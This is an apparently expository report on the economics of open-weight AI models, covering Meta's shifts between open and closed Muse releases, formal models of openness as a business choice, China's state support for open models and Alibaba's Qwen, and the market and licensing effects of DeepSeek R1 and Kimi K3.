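| Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1 | April and July 2026 | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | Downloadable, with a permissive license |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | August 2026 | Downloadable from October, with a limit on large hosts |
| Muse Wonder | October 2026 | Closed |

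Zuckerberg defended the return to openness in a second letter, *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that nobody should trust a few institutions to control superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than people. He also wants American open models to lead the world, and he asks the US government to loosen restrictions on training data and distillation, which is training a model on another model's answers. Looser rules on distillation would benefit a company behind the leaders. PPC Land found that the letter never mentions advertising.

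Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) agrees with much of Zuckerberg's case for open models but attributes his interest in them to Meta's losing position in AI. That can't be the full explanation, because Meta was also behind when it made Muse Spark a closed model. By August, however, Chinese developers were offering strong models for free, and Meta could no longer assume that customers would pay for a model that trailed the best closed ones.

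### Openness as a way to win or keep a customer

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Meta's move from Llama to Muse Spark as a reason to study openness as a business decision. The paper describes a market with three companies and two periods. A developer sells access to an AI model, and a deployer adapts that model into a product such as a coding assistant. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at a low fee, and the deployer can switch to it.

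The developer moves first. It chooses a high or low fee, *w*, and a level of openness, *η*, which covers anything that makes the model easier to adapt, including weights, documentation and tools. The deployer then chooses how much to invest in adaptation, *Q*, which also determines how much people use the product. It earns *θ* per unit of use, pays the fee, and spends *cQ*²/(1 + *η*) on the adaptation. Its profit is highest when

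*Q* = (1 + *η*)(*θ* − *w*)/2*c*.

Greater openness therefore increases use, and the developer collects its fee on every unit.

But openness can make the developer lose its customer in the second period, because some of the published tools and information also work with the entrant's model, which makes switching easier. However, the deployer's staff have learned the strengths and faults of their current model, which makes staying easier. The strength of this learning is *k*. If both developers offer the same terms in the second period, the deployer stays when *kQ* is at least as large as *η*.

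The developer then has three plans, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. Under Harvest, it opens the model fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave. Under Defend, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness enough to retain the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee so that the deployer gains enough experience to stay, even though the model is fairly open.

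The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples, in which *θ* is 5, *c* is 1, the fees are 2.5 and 0.5, and the maximum openness is 1.5.

| Strength of learning (*k*) | Best plan | First fee | Openness | Earned in period 1 | Earned in period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.8 | 0 |
| 0.21 | Defend | 2.5 | 0.36 | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.25 | Dominate | 0.5 | 1.29 | 2.6 | 6.4 |

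When learning is weak, the developer would have to give up too much income in the first period to keep the customer. At a *k* of 0.21, restricting openness brings in slightly more over both periods, 8.1 instead of 7.8. At 0.25, the low fee brings in 9.0. Openness therefore falls and then rises as learning becomes stronger, which is the main result.

A law requiring full openness can backfire. In the last row, the developer could no longer keep its customer, so it would raise its first fee from 0.5 to 2.5. The deployer would then cut its first-period investment from 5.1 to 3.1, even though the model would be easier to adapt. Society would be worse off if this loss exceeded the later benefit of easier switching. Subsidies for using AI can also backfire, because the developer may respond by raising its fee and restricting openness.

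### Openness as a matter of quality

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, leave out the competing developer and focus on how good the AI model is. They measure openness from 0, meaning no release, to 1, meaning that everything is public and anyone may use it for any purpose. API access and downloadable weights fall in between. Xu and colleagues also let openness vary by degree, but assume that all models are equally capable.

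A developer and a specialist company first agree how to divide the revenue. The developer chooses how open to make its model, and the specialist then pays to improve it. Openness makes the improvements cheaper but shifts more of the hosting costs to the specialist. As the developer opens the model, it gives up its share of revenue but gains reputation. The developer also pays a release cost, which includes managing safety risks and is higher for better models. A regulator can penalize developers whose openness falls below a threshold.

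Suppose there is no penalty and revenue equals the model's final quality. The developer would receive 60% of revenue from a nearly closed model and spend 10% on hosting. Fully opening the model would bring a reputational gain worth 30% of revenue. A weak model with a quality of 0.1 earns the developer about 0.05 if it stays nearly closed. If the developer opens it, the specialist raises its quality to 0.55. The developer then gains 0.165 in reputation and pays 0.1 for the release, which leaves 0.065, slightly more than keeping the model nearly closed.

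Keeping a stronger model of quality 0.5 nearly closed earns the developer 0.25. Opening it would cost the developer 0.215 overall, because the release is more expensive and the model could have earned a good return without the specialist's improvements. Developers should therefore open their weaker models and close their stronger ones. Qiu and colleagues point to Google, which releases less capable open models alongside better closed ones.

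### Which of Meta's decisions the theories explain

Qiu and colleagues' account fits Meta's range of models in October 2026. The smallest, Muse Glimmer, had the loosest license. The stronger Muse Spark Open had restrictions on hosting, and the strongest, Muse Wonder, was closed. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because users would run it without the protections built into Meta's own services. The extra training is an example of the higher release cost that Qiu and colleagues assume for better models.

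The same account explains Meta's decisions over time less well. It can explain why Meta closed Muse Spark in April if that model was good enough to sell and Llama 4 was not. But Meta opened a later version, Muse Spark 1.2, in October. Quality relative to Meta's other models and to free rivals explains this better than quality alone, and the calculation includes neither comparison.

Xu and colleagues explain why a developer might restrict openness when future sales become valuable, as they did for Meta in 2026. Meta's later combination of low prices and open weights resembles Dominate. But Dominate would explain that combination only if experience with Muse had become much more useful to customers within six months, and there is no direct evidence that it did. Xu and colleagues warn that differences in quality, complementary products or marketing could produce the same pattern.

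Llama doesn't fit their account. The developer in it earns money only from fees, so a company that charged nothing would gain nothing from any level of openness. Meta expected to benefit from cheaper development, greater independence and, ultimately, advertising. The complements argument explains Llama better, but not why Meta closed its models while its advertising business was still growing. To explain that, one must also consider the money Meta hoped to earn by selling access.

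Both groups also assume that the first model already exists. They can help explain whether a company will release it, but not whether the company will pay to train the next one.

### How dependable Meta is as a sponsor

Meta can afford to support open models for longer than a company like Stability AI, which had little else to sell. It needs AI for its own apps and advertising tools, so it will probably keep training models. But it decides separately whether to release them, and it has reversed that decision twice in 2026.

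Developers who had built products on Llama could keep using the weights, but after Llama 4 they waited 16 months for another open model from Meta's main line. Other sponsors released open models in the meantime, so closed labs still faced free competition. Anthropic's and OpenAI's sales grew quickly during the years Meta was releasing Llama models, and nobody outside the companies knows how much more they would have sold without Llama.

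Zuckerberg has promised that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether each model meets them. The directors might block an unsafe release, but the promise does not oblige Meta to publish anything. Zuckerberg controls the company, so the policy depends heavily on his judgment. Meta also released Muse Spark Open before its full evaluation report was ready, although it had published some safety results. If the report reveals a serious problem, Meta will not be able to recall the copies people have already downloaded.

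In his 2026 letter, Zuckerberg called even a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable". Meta had sold access to Muse Spark 1.2 for about ten weeks before it released the weights, and by then it had a better model to sell. If Meta continues this way, its free models will compete mainly with closed labs' cheaper models. That competition could weaken if Meta catches up with the leaders or earns much more from its API, because it would then have more to lose by giving its models away.

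## China's state support for open models and Alibaba's Qwen

Unlike Meta's policy, which depends on one company, China's capable open-weight models come from more than a dozen organizations, including Alibaba, which runs the country's largest cloud business, and startups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The government encourages these releases and pays for some of what the developers need, so state policy is hard to separate from business decisions. State support matters to closed labs because a government may have reasons besides profit to keep paying for models that companies might otherwise stop giving away.

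### What the government pays for

The Chinese government has promoted open-source AI since at least 2017, when it published a national AI plan. Its 2021 five-year plan encouraged open-source communities and the sharing of software, hardware designs and data. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the AI Plus initiative, a program for using AI throughout the economy. The initiative called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem" (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*). *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US commission that advises Congress on China, reports that the current five-year plan, published in March 2026, continues this support.

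*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the government has mainly created favorable conditions for open-weight models rather than directly subsidizing their developers. It trained engineers, funded research and helped build computing infrastructure. The sums that Luong and Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) report in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* fit this description, since most of the money goes to things that every AI developer uses.

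| What public money makes cheaper | Reported size |
|---|---|
| Making chips | More than $150 billion of state-led investment since 2014; a national fund raised $47.5 billion in 2024 |
| Training a model on rented computers | Provincial vouchers for 20% to 50% of the cost |
| Running a data center | Offers to cut power bills by up to 50% in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia |
| Using a model | Subsidies for API access and model licenses, with no total |
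| Open-source AI projects | "Millions" from governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou |

Only the support in the last row is specifically for openness, and it is probably the smallest. Suppose a lab needs $10 million of computing to train a model and a voucher covers $4 million. The lab saves the $4 million whether it sells the model or gives it away, so the voucher doesn't reward it for releasing the weights. The voucher does make the lab more likely to build the model, and it may help the lab survive without much revenue.

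Governments are also customers, and by March 2025 at least 72 local agencies had built DeepSeek's models into their systems. Such purchases can support open software, as the French procurement directive did.

Much of the other money is private. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Alibaba spends roughly $17 billion a year on new infrastructure. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's early work, and Meinhardt and colleagues found that the lab succeeded with little or no direct state support. China's premier invited DeepSeek's founder to a government meeting only after the lab's V3 model had attracted wide attention. In October 2026, DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion from the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

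Some funding is harder to classify as state or private. Z.ai has taken money from state entities as well as from Alibaba and Tencent. Kotasthane and colleagues also argue that private investment contains a hidden subsidy. China's capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks, which can then lend cheaply to favored industries. This could help explain why Chinese companies had registered 820 language models by early 2026, but cheap loans help closed labs as much as open ones.

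### The case for a deliberate industrial policy

Luong argues that open models strengthen Chinese industry through two processes that reinforce each other. In one, developers improve each other's models instead of starting from scratch. DeepSeek built one of its smaller reasoning models on Alibaba's Qwen. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, adapted another Qwen model to write video captions, and in late 2025 the adapted version was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

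A government has more reason to pay for this kind of sharing than a single lab does. Suppose five labs would each spend 20 to discover the same cheaper way to train models. If one lab discovers and publishes it, the other four save 80 in total, but the publisher saves nothing. A government that wants all five to succeed might therefore pay a lab to publish.

The other process takes place in factories, where a manufacturer adapts a small free model to inspect its products, collects data as the model works, and uses that data to improve the model. One factory in Guangdong used data from its cameras to reduce equipment repairs by 20%, saving about $140,000 a year. Because small models need few advanced chips, US export controls do little to prevent this.

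However, a factory that downloads a model can keep its data private, which is one reason to download it. The data will improve Qwen only if the factory shares them with Alibaba or other developers. A cofounder of Z.ai wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data were still "fragmented and scattered". Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used AI in late 2025, compared with 28.3% in the United States, although its coverage of China was weaker. So far, the factory process is largely a plan, and its advantage has not been demonstrated.

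The timing is also mixed evidence that state support led companies to release open models. The number of Chinese open models in Epoch AI's database rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, after years of official encouragement. But Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, kept its flagship models closed until June 2025, and its chief executive publicly defended that choice. The AI Plus initiative can't have caused DeepSeek's release of R1, which came seven months earlier. The government seems to have encouraged a practice that some companies had already adopted for their own reasons.

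Luong calls it "an open question" whether China prefers openness or has adapted to necessity. Kotasthane and colleagues cite Luong's paper for the firmer conclusion that the strategy is a "coherent doctrine". The policy documents show that the government wanted open-source AI, but they don't show that it chose which models companies would release.

### Whether chip controls led to open releases

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most powerful chips for training AI models. The restrictions may have encouraged open releases in two ways. Chinese labs had to design models that needed less computing, which made the models cheaper for other people to run. The labs also had fewer chips for serving customers, so they had less to lose by letting foreign companies host their models.

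Suppose a lab can answer 10 million requests a day and receives 30 million. It loses no revenue if foreign hosts answer the 20 million it would have turned away, but those hosts can also compete for the other 10 million or force the lab to charge less for them. A chip shortage therefore reduces, but does not eliminate, the revenue the lab loses by releasing its weights.

Moonshot's pause in new subscriptions after it unveiled Kimi K3 supports this account, but Kotasthane and colleagues reject the shortage as the main cause. They point out that Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese company and has released the most models. Meta released Llama while under no export controls. They add that Chinese cloud companies have idle capacity, and Luong reports that data centers in the provinces offering cheap power were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity.

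The idle capacity is weak evidence, because a data center in Inner Mongolia may have the wrong chips for a very large model. The comparison with Alibaba is better evidence, but it shows only that a company can have other reasons to release models. Alibaba sells cloud computing, while Moonshot has much less to sell besides its model, so a shortage could still matter to Moonshot even if it doesn't explain why Alibaba releases Qwen.

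Jin and colleagues studied how programmers responded to US restrictions. For GitHub projects related to language models, they measured how the average number of weekly forks changed around major US policy events, including new chip controls. A fork is a copy of a project's code that a programmer makes to use or change it.

Forks rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American group. The gap was widest around the controls that directly limited access to computing power. After 2022, Chinese researchers also focused more on compressing models and running them efficiently.

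The comparison with American programmers removes the influence of events that affected both countries equally, but not of events that affected them differently. ChatGPT, which appeared only a month after the 2022 controls, may have been one of these. Jin and colleagues therefore call the pattern consistent with a response to the restrictions. Forks measure programmers' demand for open software rather than labs' reasons for publishing their weights, although greater demand would give labs another reason to publish.

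### What a company gains when it is behind

In March 2024, before Moonshot released its main models, its founder Yang Zhilin said that it would probably be irrational to open-source a leading model, and that companies that had fallen behind might do it "to stir things up". After Moonshot released Kimi K2 openly in July 2025, Yang described the decision as partly a belief and partly a market strategy. For example, a startup could train a legal assistant on top of K2, and Moonshot would gain a customer it might never have found by itself.

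Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said, "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." A lab whose model trails the leaders loses few sales by releasing the weights, as Lerner and Tirole would have predicted, and it can attract engineers, investors and users. MiniMax, a Shanghai startup known for its open models, raised $619 million when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

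Openness also helps Chinese developers reach customers who don't trust them with their data. A foreign bank that won't send its records to a server in China can download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines. But US government testers found DeepSeek's models easier to attack than comparable American ones, and a downloaded model may still censor political topics.

Competition inside China then made it harder for companies to keep their models closed. Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software, and a company that charged for a model had to compete with many free ones. Licenses also became looser. Alibaba restricted two versions of Qwen 2.5 to research in 2024, but released Qwen3 in April 2025 under a license that allows almost any use.

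The commercial explanation fits the order of events best, because Baidu and Moonshot both changed course after DeepSeek's success in January 2025 and before the AI Plus initiative that August. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and that it earned the company respect. Respect can help a lab hire good researchers, so his explanation partly overlaps with the commercial one.

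### Whether China wants to reduce American labs' profits

A free model can reduce a closed lab's income whether or not its sponsor intended it. Kotasthane and colleagues list damage to American labs' business as one of five reasons for China's strategy.

The paper offers little evidence of an intent to deprive American labs of research money. It quotes Yang's remark about stirring things up and Lee's view that Chinese companies could not win with closed models, but both men were describing how to compete while behind, and neither said this was the aim. The paper also cites no Chinese official or policy document that names it as a goal. Jin and colleagues found that official documents linked openness to wider adoption, common technical standards and less dependence on foreign technology.

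A private company would also have little reason to pay for such a campaign alone. Suppose a Chinese lab gives up $10 in sales by releasing a model, and this causes American labs to lose $100. If most of that $100 goes to customers through lower prices, the Chinese lab may still be worse off. The government might value the American loss for strategic reasons, but in July 2026 it was considering limits on foreign downloads, which would have protected American labs. The evidence supports the view that open releases hurt American labs, which some Chinese companies and officials may welcome, but it doesn't establish that this is the purpose.

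### Qwen and Alibaba Cloud

Alibaba's motive is clearer because its chairman, Joe Tsai, has described it in public. He said Alibaba benefits because open source "will drive demand for AI", and that he expects a large need for inference. In 2026 he contrasted companies that only develop models, which struggle to earn money from open source, with companies like Alibaba and Google that also run cloud services.

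Qwen complements the computing power that Alibaba rents out. Alibaba also charges to integrate Qwen into customers' systems, and names HP and AstraZeneca among its customers. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba more cloud customers in Southeast Asia.

Training a leading open-weight model in 2026 costs about $200 million, according to an estimate that Kotasthane and colleagues cite. Alibaba spends about 85 times that much on infrastructure each year. A free model can pay for itself if it helps fill even a small part of Alibaba's data centers.

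But customers don't have to use Alibaba's data centers to run Qwen. If Alibaba keeps 20 cents of profit from each additional dollar of cloud sales, it would need $1 billion in additional sales to recover $200 million. If it hosts only a tenth of the computing that customers buy to run Qwen, they would have to spend $10 billion in total. Amazon or Microsoft could receive much of the rest without having paid for the training, much as other companies profited from Java after Sun paid to develop it.

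Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34% year over year in the quarter ending in September 2025, and its AI-related revenue more than doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers using Qwen. The published growth rates aren't enough to confirm that, because they also include spending by customers who would have bought computing anyway. Alibaba also needs models for its own services, so cloud revenue doesn't have to cover the whole cost of training them.

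Alibaba protects some of its income by keeping certain models closed, including Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. It also owns shares in Moonshot and Z.ai, and can benefit if their free models increase demand for cloud computing in China.

### How widely people use Chinese models

Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all downloads on the site and American developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of newly published derivatives (models adapted from existing ones) were based on Chinese models.

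Luong counted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen in March 2026. By August, Kotasthane and colleagues put the number above 200,000 and total downloads above one billion. They also cite a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. Chinese open models' share of its traffic rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later.

These figures can't be converted into lost sales for closed labs. An automated system may download the same model thousands of times, while a company with a million customers may download it once. OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who like to compare models and prices. Among the general public, American services received 93% of visits to the websites of leading American and Chinese language models in August 2025. Visits don't measure revenue either, but they suggest that Chinese companies had been much better at spreading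 their models than at attracting consumers to their own websites.

Scientists leave a better record, because their papers usually name the model they used. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for model names. Trained classifiers then removed false matches, such as papers about solar energy that seemed to mention a model called SOLAR. They also separated papers whose authors had used a model from those that only mentioned one, and were right about 89% of the time in tests. After Dunivin removed statements about using AI to help write the paper, 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 remained.

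Many of these papers compare several models, so including Qwen doesn't mean the authors preferred it. Dunivin therefore looked separately at papers that used only one model family.

| Share of papers using only one model family | 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI's closed models) | 44.2% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% |
| Qwen | 22.0% |
| Llama | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% |

GPT's share had been 80.9% in 2023. Qwen accounted for half of the open-weight choices in 2026, while Llama's share had fallen since 2025. Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers but accounted for 44% of the increase in open-weight use since 2023. After adjusting for other differences, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers with a Chinese affiliation used a Chinese open model, compared with 9.2% of papers with no apparent link to China.

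The odds of choosing any open-weight model were 2.23 times as high at Chinese institutions as elsewhere. If 40% of papers from elsewhere used one, about 60% of otherwise similar papers from Chinese institutions would. Language, cost and difficulty accessing American services could all contribute to the gap.

Jin and colleagues found a much smaller difference, with Chinese and American researchers engaging with Chinese models at similar rates. The studies may have measured different things, since an American researcher might include Qwen in a comparison or mention it in a paper and still choose GPT for a project that needs only one model. Jin and colleagues also found almost no references to Chinese models in US patents, although companies may prefer not to name a Chinese model in a legal document.

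### What Chinese companies sell abroad

Chinese companies offer foreign governments infrastructure, training and other services along with AI models. Huawei includes DeepSeek's models in the cloud services it sells in South Africa and other African countries. It opened a group of data centers in Egypt together with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Z.ai offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments that take part in China's Belt and Road infrastructure program. In each case the buyer may pay for chips, cloud services or technical help, even if the model is free.

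Sharma argues this repeats Huawei's strategy in telecommunications. Chinese state lenders financed network equipment for countries that could not otherwise afford it. In 2006, for example, Huawei's Chinese competitor ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion of credit for a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia became so dependent on its supplier that it later split a contract between ZTE and Huawei to regain some bargaining power.

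Replacing such equipment is expensive. The US Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks, and the approved costs later rose to $4.98 billion. Sharma expects AI customers to become similarly dependent as their engineers learn Chinese tools and build more software around Chinese models.

The comparison is weaker for the model itself, because a country can keep it and run it on another supplier's machines. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, according to Sharma, and several Southeast Asian projects use both Chinese and American models. Sharma calls the present dependence "shallow" and thinks it comes mainly from the need for the next release.

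The companies are trying to tie their models more closely to Chinese hardware. DeepSeek designed a data format for future Chinese chips, and chips from eight Chinese companies could run its spring 2026 model on the day it was released. But when Malaysia announced a national AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek on Huawei chips, it withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Sharma gives no figure for what Chinese companies earn abroad from services sold with free models, so it is unclear whether that revenue could pay for many new models.

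### Signs that the government may restrict releases

The government's support has limits. At an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" but also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable. Graham Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that officials had not decided how to balance the two.

Officials were already discussing export controls that month, partly out of concern that people could use strong models to attack computer systems. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities, according to RANE (2026), a risk analysis company. Regulators asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether foreigners should still be able to download Chinese models freely. Companies reportedly warned that tighter controls would make it harder to compete abroad.

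On October 16, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned or restricted exports. The draft would restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Models that companies had already released would be exempt, and future open releases could receive automatic permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of models trained on what the government considers "core data", and restrict those trained on "important data" regardless of size.

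Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and the consultancy Timewell puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8 at about 2.4 trillion, so both are above the size limit. Size is a crude measure, since a smaller model may be more capable if its developer trained it better. But officials can use it to identify the largest models without testing them.

The first decisions were permissive. On October 22, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them abroad. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available for download within a week of the draft. Kotasthane and colleagues had predicted in August that China might require licenses for models above a certain size, but not until late 2028. The draft came ten weeks later and included a size limit, although automatic permission makes it much milder than the restriction they predicted.

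*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the proposed controls would not apply to foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an API. If the government later stopped giving automatic permission, a Chinese lab could still sell access from its own servers, but foreign companies could not download and host its newest large models. Closed labs would then compete with one Chinese seller for each of those models instead of many hosts.

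## The releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. Each came close to the best closed models of its time, and share prices fell sharply after each release. But R1 was extremely cheap to use, while Moonshot priced K3 at about half as much as a leading American model and restricted who could host it.

### What the two models offered

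*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the models and the falls in share prices that followed their releases. Most of the figures below come from it.

| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | January 20, 2025 | July 16, 2026, with weights by July 27 |
| Parameters | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 104 billion |
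| Standing at release | Level with OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and science | Third on a broad index of abilities |
| Price per million tokens read | $0.55 | $3 |
| Price per million tokens written | $2.19 | $15 |
| A closed rival's price for writing | $60 (o1-preview) | $30 (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Main funders | The hedge fund High-Flyer | Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan and other investors |

R1 also seemed cheap to build. DeepSeek put the computing cost of the underlying general model at $5.6 million. It later reported spending another $294,000 on the reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) that made R1 better at reasoning. Stanford's AI Index had estimated costs of $79 million for GPT-4 and $170 million for the largest Llama 3.1 model. But the $5.6 million left out earlier research and trial runs, and outside analysts doubted DeepSeek's account of its costs.

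Moonshot made no similar claim about K3. It had more money to spend, having raised over $2 billion in May 2026 from backers including the delivery company Meituan and the state-owned phone company China Mobile, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). China Mobile's money was an investment, unlike the vouchers and cheap electricity that Chinese governments offer AI developers.

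The testing company Artificial Analysis scored K3 at 57 on its index of abilities, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. On a test of long office projects, K3 came second to Fable 5.

K3's price per token makes it look cheaper than it is, because it produces so many tokens. It produced about 130 million on the full set of tests, compared with 63 million for the median model. At $15 per million, those tokens account for $1,950 of the $2,437 it cost to test K3. K3's tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but the full set of tests cost only 29% less.

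| Model | Cost of the full test suite | Tokens written per second |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $640 | 52 |

Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 was slightly less capable than K3 but cost 71% less to test and ran five times as fast. Customers who mainly wanted a cheap model already had one before K3 appeared. K3 gave customers a downloadable model for harder work, at a price closer to what closed labs charged.

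### How share prices moved

Taboga measured each change between the closing prices on the first and last days of a short window. For R1 he chose January 24 to 27, 2025, because investors reacted only after seeing adoption figures and outside analyses. For K3, which had an immediate effect, he chose July 15 to 17, 2026. The first window included a weekend, so it covers one day of trading, while the second covers two.

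| | After R1 | After K3 |
|---|---|---|
| World shares | −0.9% | −1.7% |
| World technology shares | −4.2% | −4.4% |
| World semiconductor shares | −12.0% | −6.7% |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No data | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | No data | −5.0% |
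| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Amazon | +0.2% | −3.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | No data | −1.8% |
| Tencent | +1.4% | −1.3% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Xiaomi | +0.7% | +3.9% |

The broad US indexes fell by almost the same amount after both releases, but different companies lost the most. After R1, the largest losses were among companies that supply AI computing. Investors reasoned that if DeepSeek could train a leading model for a few million dollars, other labs might need far fewer chips than Nvidia expected to sell.

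K3 gave investors less reason to expect this. Taboga thinks they learned instead that another company could offer a model of this quality at roughly the existing price. The companies with the most to lose were those selling similar models and little else. Before K3, Z.ai had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and MiniMax had the only open model that accepted images and video as input.

Taboga does not claim that the releases caused these changes. Companies were also reporting earnings during both windows. In July 2026, investors were reassessing semiconductor shares for other reasons, and the war between the United States and Iran had escalated again. Such news could make a model's effect look smaller or larger than it was. If K3 lowered a company's share price by 5% while good earnings raised it by 3%, the share would fall by only about 2%. Taboga therefore warns against treating the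 falls as an upper limit on the releases' effect.

The figures also include movements in the whole market. Nvidia fell 14 percentage points more than the Nasdaq 100 after R1 and 1.5 points more after K3. This rough comparison supports Taboga's view that the releases affected chipmakers differently, although it can't separate the effect of K3 from that of the other semiconductor news.

The evidence about Chinese labs is harder to compare over time because Z.ai and MiniMax did not list their shares until January 2026 (CnTechPost, *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch*, 2026). Their shares might have fallen just as sharply after R1 if investors had been able to trade them.

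The window for K3 also closed ten days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Investors knew about the planned release, but they were also reacting to a strong new competitor. A closed model with the same abilities might have had much the same effect, so the study can't show how much of the losses came from the decision to make K3 open-weight.

### What it means to redistribute rents

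In economics, a rent is income beyond what a company needs to stay in business. Taboga argues that open-weight models redistribute rents among the companies involved in AI rather than eliminating them. In the earlier example of a computer and its operating system, making the operating system free moved rent from its seller, which lost 16, to the computer's seller, which gained 20.

Besides the weights, a business that buys AI needs chips to run the model, software that connects it to documents and other tools, and often a supplier it can hold responsible when something goes wrong. Companies that sell these things can keep earning money when the model becomes cheap. This could explain why Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi lost little or nothing after K3 even though all three develop models. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so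 R1 did not lead to the collapse in demand for chips that some investors had feared.

The American companies fit this explanation less well. Alphabet's shares fell 6.5% even though it has a search engine, a cloud business and its own chips, while futures linked to Anthropic fell only 1.8%. Taboga cautions that the futures are hard to compare with ordinary shares, because they trade on cryptocurrency exchanges and may have few buyers and sellers.

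Share prices also can't show whether the total rent stayed the same. That would require comparing the combined profits of chipmakers, cloud companies and labs with an estimate of what they would have been without R1 and K3. Part of the rent may have gone to customers through lower prices rather than to any AI company. Taboga's evidence is stronger on which companies are exposed than on what happened to the total. Anthropic and OpenAI have some protection because they sell coding tools and long-term contracts along with their models, but he warns that margins could shrink at labs that depend heavily on selling models before they have built up other products.

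### How free Kimi K3 is

R1's license let anyone host the model and sell access to it without paying DeepSeek. Moonshot's license for K3 is more restrictive. According to Willison (2026), the license for Moonshot's previous model, K2, required only the largest commercial users to display the model's name. The license in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* keeps a similar condition and adds one for companies that sell access to the model.

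A hosting company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates have received more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to K3. The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

Companies of any size can use K3 internally without an agreement. A bank, for example, could run it on its own machines to review loan applications. A software company could build K3 into a legal assistant without an agreement, as long as customers got a specific product and not general access to the model. A product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue would have to display K3's name.

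The license doesn't specify what a hosting company must pay. Three people told Reuters that Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 (*Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*). The talks were at an early stage in August 2026, and the companies still had to agree on how to divide the revenue, who could see the data and how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud platforms.

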